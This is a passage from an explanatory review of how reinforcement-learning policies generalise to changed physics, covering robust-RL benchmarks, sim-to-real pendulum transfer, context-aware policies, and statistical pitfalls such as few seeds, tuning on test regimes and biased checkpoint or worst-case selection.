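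The main comparison tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 of those settings, with five training seeds per method. Scores were scaled so that 0 usually meant a random policy and 100 a strong reference. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew. Robust methods scored higher on average at all four levels of shift, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

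The levels measure distance from the default, not difficulty. In LunarLander, for example, gravity at 0.85 times the default belongs to a higher level than gravity at 1.15 times the default, although the weaker gravity gives the craft more time to brake.

Domain randomisation had to extrapolate in this benchmark. On the three locomotion tasks, the randomised version of SAC trained with gravity, body shape and actuator strength within 10% of their defaults, while the tests changed them by up to 40%. The mildest test level was at the edge of the training range, and the other three were outside it. When the test changed the physics, methods that vary the physics in training were still the strongest of those that learn by interacting with a simulator. However, each test changed only one constant, and on these tasks it was always one of the three that training had varied.

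In a separate set of 44 settings, mostly on the Hopper task, some methods also performed best under shifts they were not designed for. Randomised SAC performed best under changed physics, as intended, but also under delays. A version of PPO that trains against corrupted observations performed best under both corrupted observations and corrupted actions. Among the methods that learn from fixed data, the best performer depended on the kind of shift.

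Some of the robust methods' advantage came from the algorithms they extend. Chen and colleagues separated the two by comparing methods both with their own base algorithm and with the average of all six standard algorithms:

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Varies or attacks the physics during training | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Changes how an interacting agent learns | 5.5 | 9.5 |
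| Learns a generative model from fixed data | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The third type has the largest gain in the last column, but only about a quarter of that gain remains when it is compared with the base algorithm, and the 95% interval for the remainder includes zero. Two of the three methods in the second row trained for about 5 million steps, following their original settings, while the plain PPO agents trained for 2 million. The extra training could account for some of those two methods' gain.

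When Chen and colleagues changed the physics, sensing and timing together, performance dropped more than it did under any single change. The best method that learned by interaction and the best that learned from fixed data both fell below half of their nominal scores.

An agent can also succeed at a task while overstraining the robot. In a simulated drawer-opening task, PPO with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes under conditions beyond its training ranges, but it exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode. A method that also penalised joint strain opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

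### A pendulum on real hardware

When a policy is tested in simulation, an experimenter can choose training ranges that are certain to contain the test values. But nobody knows all the constants of a real machine exactly, and the simulator leaves out some effects. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained policies in simulation and ran them on a cart and pendulum in their laboratory. One policy swings the pendulum up from hanging, and another takes over near the top to balance it.

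The balancing policy needed no randomisation. It trained in a detailed model of the apparatus and, on the hardware, recovered from taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. A swing-up policy trained in much the same way broke a plastic wheel on the cart in under two seconds. It once changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. Xu and Tran then added a filter that moves the voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the network's command at each 0.01-second step.

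The runs with the filter used different amounts of randomisation. Some used a curriculum that started with no variation and steadily widened the ranges over the first episodes. The simulated results below come from 100 trials with the strongest disturbances.

| Constants randomised | Range | Curriculum | Simulated swing-ups | Worked on the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two runs) | None | None | 82 and 83 | No |
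| All | ±10% | 100 episodes | 88 | No |
| Three motor constants | ±5% | 100 episodes | 100 | Yes |
| Three motor constants and hinge friction | ±10% | 500 episodes | 88 | No |
| Three motor constants and hinge friction | ±10% | None | 0 | No |

Only the policy trained with three constants randomised within a 5% range worked on the real pendulum, typically taking 15 to 40 seconds to get it upright and stable. A policy trained with every constant randomised swung the pendulum for 200 seconds but never brought it close enough to the top for the balancing policy to take over.

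The successful run differed from the others in the number of constants, the width of the range or the length of the curriculum, and often in more than one of these, so the experiment can't show which mattered. There was also no version without a curriculum. Xu and Tran describe their results as evidence from a limited campaign, but the results fit the simulated comparison above, where wider ranges often brought no further gain.

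The policy in the last row never swung the pendulum up, but selecting policies by return would have picked it. Its average return was the highest in the table, about −912, compared with −1,747 for the policy that worked. The reward is a sum of penalties, and the policy loses about 10 points for each step the pendulum hangs, so a full seven-second trial spent hanging would score around −7,000. A return of −912 suggests that the trials ended early, perhaps because the cart ran off its track, before more penalties built up.

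### When training without noise works better

Training in the test regime can produce a worse policy than training in a simpler one. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) named this the Indoor-Training Effect, after the question of whether to practise tennis indoors or outside in the wind. They added random noise to the transition functions of the Atari games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, which changes how the games respond to actions but does not vary physical constants such as gravity.

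In testing, two agents played each noisy version of the game, one trained in that version and the other in the original game without noise. Across 60 variations, the agent trained without noise sometimes scored higher. The same thing happened with changes other than random noise, such as different behaviour by the ghosts in Pac-Man.

They link the effect to exploration. When the two agents had explored mostly the same situations during training, the one trained without noise tended to do better, perhaps because the rules of the game are easier to learn when noise doesn't obscure them. When noise led to situations the other agent had never explored, the agent trained with noise tended to do better.

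Undertraining could explain at least part of this. The best possible policy for the noisy game is, by definition, at least as good there as any policy learned elsewhere. If an agent trained with noise does worse in that game than one trained without it, it has not reached the best policy, either because it needed more training steps or because it settled on a worse one. The exploration account is compatible with both. An experimenter could tell these apart by training the losing agent for several times as long. If it overtakes the other agent, it was undertrained. If its return stays flat and lower, more steps alone don't help, and the next thing to try is continuing the other agent's training with noise.

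The effect does not always hold. In Yang's LunarLander tests, PPL agents trained in wind succeeded in wind more often than those trained in calm air. A curriculum like Xu and Tran's is a compromise in which the agent learns the basic task in steady conditions before training in varied ones.

### Telling the policy its physics

A simple way to give a policy information about the physics is to append the physical constants to its observation, so that a CartPole agent receives gravity and the pole's length along with the usual four numbers. This makes the problem fully observed, but the network must still extrapolate when tested outside the training range, because some of its inputs are then larger or smaller than any in training.

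Extra inputs describing the physics are useless to an agent trained in a single regime and may harm its performance. They never change during training, so the agent can't learn what they mean. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) measured how much harm such inputs can do. They gave CartPole agents up to 100 inputs that had no effect on the physics, all set to 1 during training and to 0 in the test.

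With no irrelevant inputs, every design they compared scored close to the maximum, and a single one made little difference. With more, the agents that received the constants as ordinary inputs did much worse. The likely reason is simple arithmetic. Each unit in the network's first layer computes

$$w_s \cdot s + w_c \cdot c + b$$

from the state $s$, the context $c$ and a fixed offset $b$. While the irrelevant inputs stay at 1, their weights simply add to the offset. When the inputs drop to 0, that contribution disappears, and the unit's output shifts in every state. The more irrelevant inputs there are, the larger the shift can be.

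Beukman and colleagues proposed the Decision Adapter, which keeps the context separate from the state. A second network takes the context as input and produces the weights of a small module inside the policy, and the module adds a correction to what the policy computes from the state. With 100 irrelevant inputs, this design still balanced the pole well and scored clearly higher than the ordinary design did with only 20. It also performed better when the irrelevant inputs varied randomly around 1 in training and around 0 in the test, and on a four-legged robot with varying mass. But it needs the true constants, and it performed worse when they were noisy or the training range was too narrow.

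Agents don't always need to be told the physics to generalise well. In another CartPole test, agents were trained on pole lengths of 1, 4 and 6, then tested on 301 lengths from 0.1 to 10, so about half of the test range lay outside the training range. By the end of training, agents that were not given the length generalised about as well as those that were, but they needed more than 600,000 steps to reach an average return of 400, while most of the informed designs needed fewer than 100,000. A comparison at 200,000 steps would therefore have shown the informed agents generalising much better, an advantage that longer training almost removes.

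Information about the physics matters more when different regimes require opposite actions. Beukman and colleagues built a simple task in which a coefficient determines how far and in which direction an action moves the state. When all the coefficients were positive, a policy that wasn't given the coefficient did only slightly worse than one that was. When some were negative, the same action could move the state in opposite directions, and the policy without the coefficient failed.

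In the 2021 paper that introduced the CARL library, AutoML's researchers trained DQN agents on LunarLander with 100 gravity values drawn from a normal distribution. Its mean was 3.7, the gravity of Mars, and its standard deviation was 1.45. Some agents could observe gravity and others could not. On Mars and the Moon, which the training distribution covered, agents that observed gravity scored higher and crashed less often.

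The other four test sites were formally out of distribution, but they posed very different problems:

- Pluto's gravity, 0.62, is only just outside the central 95% of the training distribution, and one or two of the 100 training values probably fell below it. The agents crashed least often there, because the craft falls slowly, though fewer landings earned top scores, probably because the agents wasted fuel preparing for a harder descent.
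- Earth and Neptune required real extrapolation, since Earth's gravity is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. Agents of both kinds landed safely in some episodes but crashed more often.
- Jupiter's gravity, 24.8, exceeds the 17.5 units of acceleration that the default engine can produce. If the engine kept its default strength, no policy could have braked there, whatever it knew.

For the test, the researchers also raised the crash penalty from 100 points to 10,000. One extra crash in 100 episodes lowers the average by about 99 points, so these averages mostly reflect how often the agent crashed and aren't comparable with ordinary LunarLander scores.

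Giving a frozen policy false physical constants tests whether it uses them, and takes little compute. An experimenter can run the policy under a gravity of 19.6 m/s² while reporting 9.8, then repeat the episodes with the correct value reported. If the return stays the same, the policy either doesn't use the reported value or performs equally well when it is wrong, and any advantage over an uninformed policy came from training.

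### Calculating experience in other regimes

Training in many regimes can be too expensive, for instance when each one needs a new robot. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, developed a method that gathers experience in one regime and uses the equations of motion to estimate what would have happened in nearby ones. If the agent took an action under constants $c_0$ and arrived in state $s'$, the method estimates the next state under slightly different constants $c$ as

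$$s' + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0)$$

and adjusts the reward in a similar way. The learning algorithm then trains on the adjusted transitions, with $c$ as an input to the policy.

For gravity in CartPole, this straight-line estimate from the default is exact over one step, because the accelerations change in proportion to gravity. For the pole's length, it can be far off, because the angular acceleration near upright is inversely proportional to the length. The estimate predicts that a pole of twice the default length wouldn't accelerate at all, but its acceleration would be half the default pole's.

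Chapman and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the estimated value of an action grows with the square of the distance from $c_0$, provided that the physics and the policy are smooth enough. The proof also requires the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, to be below a certain limit. In CartPole, an uncorrected lean grows by about 8% per step, which puts that limit at about 0.93, below the common setting of 0.99. The method may still work at 0.99, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. They report that the method generalised about as well as domain randomisation in their simulated tests.

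An agent trained this way runs in only one regime in the simulator, but it also learns from transitions calculated for other regimes, so testing it in one of those is no longer extrapolation in the usual sense. The calculated transitions start from states the agent reached under the original physics, so they add little experience of the large pole angles that stronger gravity can cause. When the simulator can draw a new gravity value at each reset, as CartPole's can, domain randomisation gives exact data with less effort.

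### Inferring the physics from recent steps

A policy with memory can work out the constants for itself. In CartPole near upright, one step changes the pole's angular velocity by

$$\Delta\dot\theta \approx 0.02 \times \frac{g\theta - F/M}{0.621}$$

at the default length and masses. The agent knows its push and observes the angle and the change in angular velocity, so it could solve this equation for $g$ after a single step, as long as the pole isn't exactly upright. If both gravity and the pole's length vary, it needs at least two steps with different leans.

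At a lean of 0.05 radians, doubling gravity changes $\Delta\dot\theta$ by only 0.016 radians per second, while the push contributes 0.29. An agent with exact sensors could still detect the difference, but with errors of 0.05 radians per second in each reading, it would have to combine readings from many steps while the pole falls faster than usual.

With varied training, a network learns to estimate physical parameters such as gravity, using either a fixed number of past steps or an internal memory that it updates. Benjamins and colleagues point out that agents for Atari games have long used a simple version of this, since they receive several recent frames at once. As with domain randomisation, whether a test requires extrapolation depends on the training range. A network trained only on gravities up to 20 may estimate 20 when the true value is 30, and the policy would then respond too weakly.

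One common method trains a policy with access to the true physical constants, then trains a second network to replace that information with an estimate from recent observations and actions. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) combined these two stages into one method, SPARC. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they tested a single policy on 100 cars not used in its training, without giving it the cars' properties. They also tested the method on simulated robots in wind, and report robust generalisation in both settings.

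A policy driving a car it has never driven before is still interpolating if the car's mass, power and grip lie between those of cars in the training set. Results on unseen vehicles are more informative when reported with the distance in these properties between each test car and the nearest training cars.

The other benchmarks give mixed evidence that memory helps. RL² used memory but did worse on average than simpler agents in Packer and colleagues' tests. In RobustRLlib, the PPO variant that performed best with corrupted observations had a memory of 100 steps, but it also trained against an adversary and for longer than plain PPO, so its lead can't be credited to memory alone.

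An experimenter can isolate the value of memory by training three agents on the same range of physics: one with neither memory nor the physical constants, one that is given the constants, and one that has to infer them using memory. CartPole's usual ranges are too easy for this comparison, because Packer and colleagues' A2C agents had a perfect success rate there without either aid.

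## Random seeds, tuning and the choice of test settings

Experiments that compare agents with and without memory are meant to show how memory affects a learning method, but each training run produces only one agent. A run with a new seed starts from different network weights and gathers different experience, so its policy may behave quite differently under strong gravity. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to one animal. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times reveals a lot about that rat but little about the subspecies, and testing one agent many times likewise reveals little about the algorithm.

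### Five runs and a thousand more episodes

Suppose an experimenter trains five CartPole agents that differ only in their seeds, freezes them and tests each for 100 episodes in a hard regime. Their average returns are 500, 500, 480, 40 and 30. The mean is 310, but no agent scored near that, because three of the policies balance the pole and two drop it almost at once.

Testing each policy for 1,000 more episodes would measure these five averages more precisely, but it wouldn't show how a sixth agent would do. With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes per run, the standard error of the mean is

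$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between episodes of the same run. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. Here the standard error is about 112 steps. Even if $\sigma_w$ were 100 steps, which is generous because a run that averages 500 can't vary at all, the extra episodes would lower it by less than a tenth of a step.

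The 95% confidence interval for the mean therefore depends on what the experimenter counts as an independent observation:

| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All 500 test episodes as independent, with $\sigma_w$ = 100 | 288 to 332 |
| Five runs, Student's t | −2 to 622 |
| Five runs, bootstrap | 124 to 496 |

A confidence interval can be far too narrow if it is calculated as though 100 episodes of one policy were 100 separately trained agents. For this reason, *PAVE* (2026), a study of robot policies, counts the seed as the independent unit. Successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent either, as *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

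Student's t assumes that run scores follow a bell curve, and here its interval includes returns that CartPole can't produce. The bootstrap draws five scores at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and averages them. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. This interval stays within the possible range, but it is so wide that it mainly shows that five runs are too few.

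A plot with one dot per run would be more useful than any of these intervals because it would show the two clusters, which trimming can hide. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, here one run at each end, and gives 340. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns against using it this way. Some of its DQN agents in LunarLander flew away and collected large penalties until the time limit, and dropping them would conceal a real weakness of the algorithm.

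### How many runs are enough?

If a method fails in 40% of runs, there is a 28% chance that three runs will all succeed or all fail, making the method look consistent. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

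Detecting rare failures takes more runs. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of DQN agents did very badly on the PuddleWorld task, so ten runs had a 60% chance of including none of them. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap confidence intervals on that task. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, recommends at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, because bootstrap intervals from fewer runs too often missed the true value.

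Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe a way to evaluate algorithms on large benchmarks with less compute. They trained 100 runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games, which do not vary physics, and found that bootstrap intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game if they pooled all the games. Pooling doesn't help someone who wants a result for one gravity setting.

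The variation between runs in the nominal regime can be a misleading guide to how many seeds are needed. When Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro moved PPO agents from Gym's CartPole to the ODE version, the standard deviation across seeds rose from 14 points to 37. Five seeds would typically have given an interval of about 47 points on either side of the ODE mean of 76. The 200-step cap probably reduced the differences between seeds in the Gym version.

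*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for supervised learning, mostly found that models with similar training performance did not differ widely on new data, although it cites earlier findings that they can. Excluding two datasets, the average standard deviation was 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on familiar data.

With few runs, an unreliable method may also not differ significantly from a much better one. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 ways of choosing the terrain on which simulated four-legged robots train, with five seeds for each method on each robot. The slopes, stairs, gaps and bumps varied, while gravity stayed the same. On one robot, the best method succeeded in 91.2% of episodes. A method that averaged 90.2% was significantly worse, but one that averaged 70.3% was not significantly worse, because its standard deviation was 26.4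 points. Gilewicz and colleagues point out that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal.

### Paired comparisons

Pairing removes variation that two conditions share. Suppose the five CartPole policies were tested with sampled actions, and the experimenter retests the same policies with greedy ones. They now score 500, 500, 490, 90 and 70, so the mean rises by 20. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval of 20 ± 350 for this difference. Subtracting run by run gives differences of 0, 0, 10, 50 and 40, and an interval of 20 ± 29. This interval still includes zero, but it excludes a large change in either direction, if the differences are roughly normally distributed.

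The same subtraction works for one policy in two regimes, but it is less certain to help when two methods train separately. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same 50 random seeds for every method, averages the 50 differences between paired runs, and bootstraps over the seeds. How much this pairing narrows the confidence interval depends on how strongly the paired results are correlated, and the runs diverge as soon as the two methods choose different actions.

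### Tuning on the test regimes

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter fixes before training. Suppose the experimenter trains agents at a gravity of 9.8 with 20 different combinations of hyperparameters and keeps the combination that does best at 29.4. The test at 29.4 is then no longer zero-shot, even though no agent trained there, because the experimenter used results from that regime to choose the hyperparameters.

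Luck inflates the result further. If all 20 settings are equally good and each run has a 60% chance of balancing the pole at 29.4, then with five runs per setting there is an 80% chance that at least one setting succeeds in all five. The experimenter would then report a perfect score for a method that fails in two runs out of five on average. Retraining with new seeds would show that the score was luck, but a setting that did suit 29.4 better would keep its advantage. To remove this leak, the experimenter has to tune and test in separate regimes, for example tuning at 14.7 and testing at 19.6 and above.

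Results can depend heavily on the random seed even when the task stays the same. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tuned algorithms on some seeds and tested the chosen settings on five others. On Acrobot, the best settings that one tuning method found performed more than four times worse on the new seeds. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on separate ones, although tuning on more than three generally made the test results worse because it made the search harder.

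The choice of tuning regimes also matters. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that tuned on two randomly chosen tasks and then evaluated on all six. The conclusions varied widely between experiments, even with 100 tuning seeds, and varied more with three. Tuning at a single gravity setting could likewise favour one method by chance.

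Unequal tuning can change a ranking even without a leak. In *CRAX*, three PPO-based methods had rewards between 25 and 34 on one task when PPO's limit on the size of each update was 0.3. Lowering the limit to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81, which put them ahead of a fourth method. Each method in a comparison therefore needs a similar amount of tuning, on the same regimes.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

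Saving many checkpoints and reporting the one with the best hard-regime score creates the same two problems. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 20 points, the highest score will be about 31 points too high on average.

Agarwal and colleagues found a case where this kind of selection reversed a ranking. The reported score for CURL, an Atari method, was based on the maximum during training, while the earlier score for its competitor, DER, was based on performance at the end, so CURL appeared to be better. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's reported result, and their full analysis strongly favoured DER.

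A held-out test can show how much selection inflated a chosen checkpoint's score. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a study of a compressed robot policy, the best checkpoint succeeded in 24 of 36 trials on the layouts used for selection and 18 of 36 on new ones. The two neighbouring checkpoints scored 20 and 21 on the new layouts. The study still reported 18 because it had fixed its choice of checkpoint before the held-out test. Luck may not explain the whole drop, since the policy's training data included the selection layouts.

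Choosing checkpoints on the test data can also have little effect on the results. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a benchmark for steering ships, first chose its checkpoints this way, then chose them again using October data and scored them on November and December. For one method, the chosen checkpoint changed in 8 of 12 runs, but the two reported comparisons with that method changed by less than half a percentage point.

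*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies language models, measures the inflation directly. It chooses a checkpoint using half of the test items and scores it on both halves. The difference between the two scores estimates how much of the apparent gain won't carry over to new items. An experimenter could split CartPole's test episodes in the same way to estimate the inflation, but the test still wouldn't be zero-shot, because the checkpoint would be chosen using episodes from the test regime.

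### Choosing regimes after seeing the results

An experimenter can also bias a comparison by choosing which test regimes to report, without changing any policy. If two equally good methods are compared in ten regimes and each result is an independent coin toss, the favoured method has a 95% chance of winning at least three. A paper that reported only three of those wins would appear to show a consistent advantage, even though the methods are equally good.

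There are often several reasonable tests, and an experimenter choosing between them in good faith can reach a different conclusion depending on the choice. In the quadruped benchmark, one training method raises the difficulty of the terrain as the robot succeeds, while another replays levels on which the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On mild random terrain, a robot called Barkour succeeded in 60.1% of episodes with the first method and 31.1% with the second. On structured terrain such as stairs and trenches, which no method had trained on, the rates were 42.8% and 45.2%.

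Methods can rank differently even on tasks with the same name. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained algorithms separately on two versions of Hopper, with 30 seeds. Two algorithms that plan or learn with a model did as well as SAC or better in the Gym version, but earned no reward in the DeepMind version. The versions differ in the robot's joints, the reward and the rules for ending an episode, so the study did not test frozen policies under new physics. They conclude that researchers need to justify their choice of benchmark, which they rarely do.

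The safest course is to fix the regimes before testing any policy and report all of them. The random draws and the statistical tests also need to be fixed early. When Keshari evaluated the same ProcGen policies on three different draws of levels, the p-value for one difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. (ProcGen does not vary physics.)

### Regimes built to make agents fail

Sometimes the designer chooses the difficulty of a test based on how agents behave, as Packer and colleagues did with their ranges for CartPole. This is sensible for a benchmark, since a test that every agent passes can't separate good methods from bad ones. But the resulting failure rate mainly reflects where the designer set the range.

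Gilewicz and colleagues used one robot to choose their terrain ranges, so that the levels were neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. On that robot, the best method solved 43% of levels at full difficulty. On three of the other four robots, no method solved more than 5%, so the main results use terrain features a quarter as large. The success rates apply only to the difficulty tested. On the Go1 robot, their most consistently strong method solved 62.3% of levels at a quarter of full difficulty, 50.6% at half and 19.1% at full.

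Calculating a general failure rate requires knowing how often each regime occurs. Suppose a CartPole policy fails in 1% of episodes at a gravity of 9.8, 5% at 14.7 and 70% at 29.4. These same test results give a general failure rate of 25% if the three regimes are equally common, but about 1.1% if they make up 98%, 1.9% and 0.1% of episodes.

### Why worst-case scores exaggerate failure

Averages can hide a regime in which a policy always fails, so some studies report results on the worst cases instead. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue in *No Regrets* that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary. They sample 10,000 random solvable levels and report the success rate on the fraction of them where the agent does worst.

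This measure is biased if the same episodes are used both to pick the worst levels and to score them. For example, if a policy succeeds half the time on every level and is run four times on each, it will by chance fail all four episodes on about 6.25% of levels and succeed only once on another 25%. The "worst" quarter of levels then consists of the first group and three-quarters of the second. The average measured success rate on those levels is 19%, although the true rate is 50%.

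Gilewicz and colleagues avoid this by running every level in two separate passes of four episodes. They rank the levels on the first pass, score the worst quarter on the second, then swap the passes and average the two results. In a simulation of the example above with 2,000 levels, this method gave 49%, while ranking and scoring on the same pass gave 19%. Rutherford and colleagues had used a simpler version, rerunning the agent on its worst levels before scoring it.

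The correction can change how robust a policy seems. On one robot, the strong method from the previous section succeeded in 87.7% of episodes across all mild-terrain levels and 88.0% on the worst quarter of them, so its failures seem to have had little to do with the level. If all the levels were equally hard, scoring the worst quarter on the same pass used to pick it would have given about 67% and wrongly suggested that the policy was weak on those levels.

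If levels differ in difficulty, two passes still leave an error. A ranking based on four episodes per level will miss some of the hardest levels and include easier ones, so the corrected score tends to be too optimistic about the true worst quarter. More episodes per level reduce this error. With five gravity settings and hundreds of episodes each, the worst setting is usually obvious and neither problem matters much. Both matter on a fine grid of gravities and pole lengths with a few episodes in each cell.

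### Castro's case for separate lists and fewer averages

In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Pablo Samuel Castro of Google DeepMind recommends that researchers state which environments they used for training and which for evaluation, ideally keep the two sets separate, and use only the evaluation set to compare algorithms. Castro gives the example of Atari games, where researchers once tuned on a few games and evaluated on others, but now often do both on the same set.

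"Training" here means developing and tuning the algorithm, which then learns each evaluation game from scratch. A report of a frozen-policy test on new physics therefore needs to list three sets of regimes: those the policy learned in, those used for tuning and checkpoint choice, and those used for the reported scores.

Castro also advises researchers to rely less on aggregate scores and to analyse each game. With five seeds per game, the ranking of DQN and the later algorithm Rainbow changed depending on which games were averaged. Results for individual games can also help explain a method's gains, for example if they all come from games of one kind. For CartPole, an average over many regimes might hide that a method fails only with longer poles, which would suggest a specific fault in its responses.

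This advice is in tension with that of Agarwal and colleagues, who recommend better aggregates because pooling many games makes up for having few runs of each. Drawing separate conclusions for each regime requires more runs. Training dozens of agents on CartPole takes little compute, so there is little reason to accept a pooled average for that task.

### What to report

- The number of training runs, including failed ones, and each run's score in every regime.
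- Intervals calculated over runs, with paired differences where two conditions share the same policies or seeds.
- The regimes and seeds used for training, for tuning and for the final test.
- How many hyperparameter settings each method tried.
- The rule for choosing a checkpoint, and whether it was in place before the test.
- When and why the experimenter chose the test regimes, with results for all of them.
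- For worst-case scores, which episodes ranked the regimes and which scored them.
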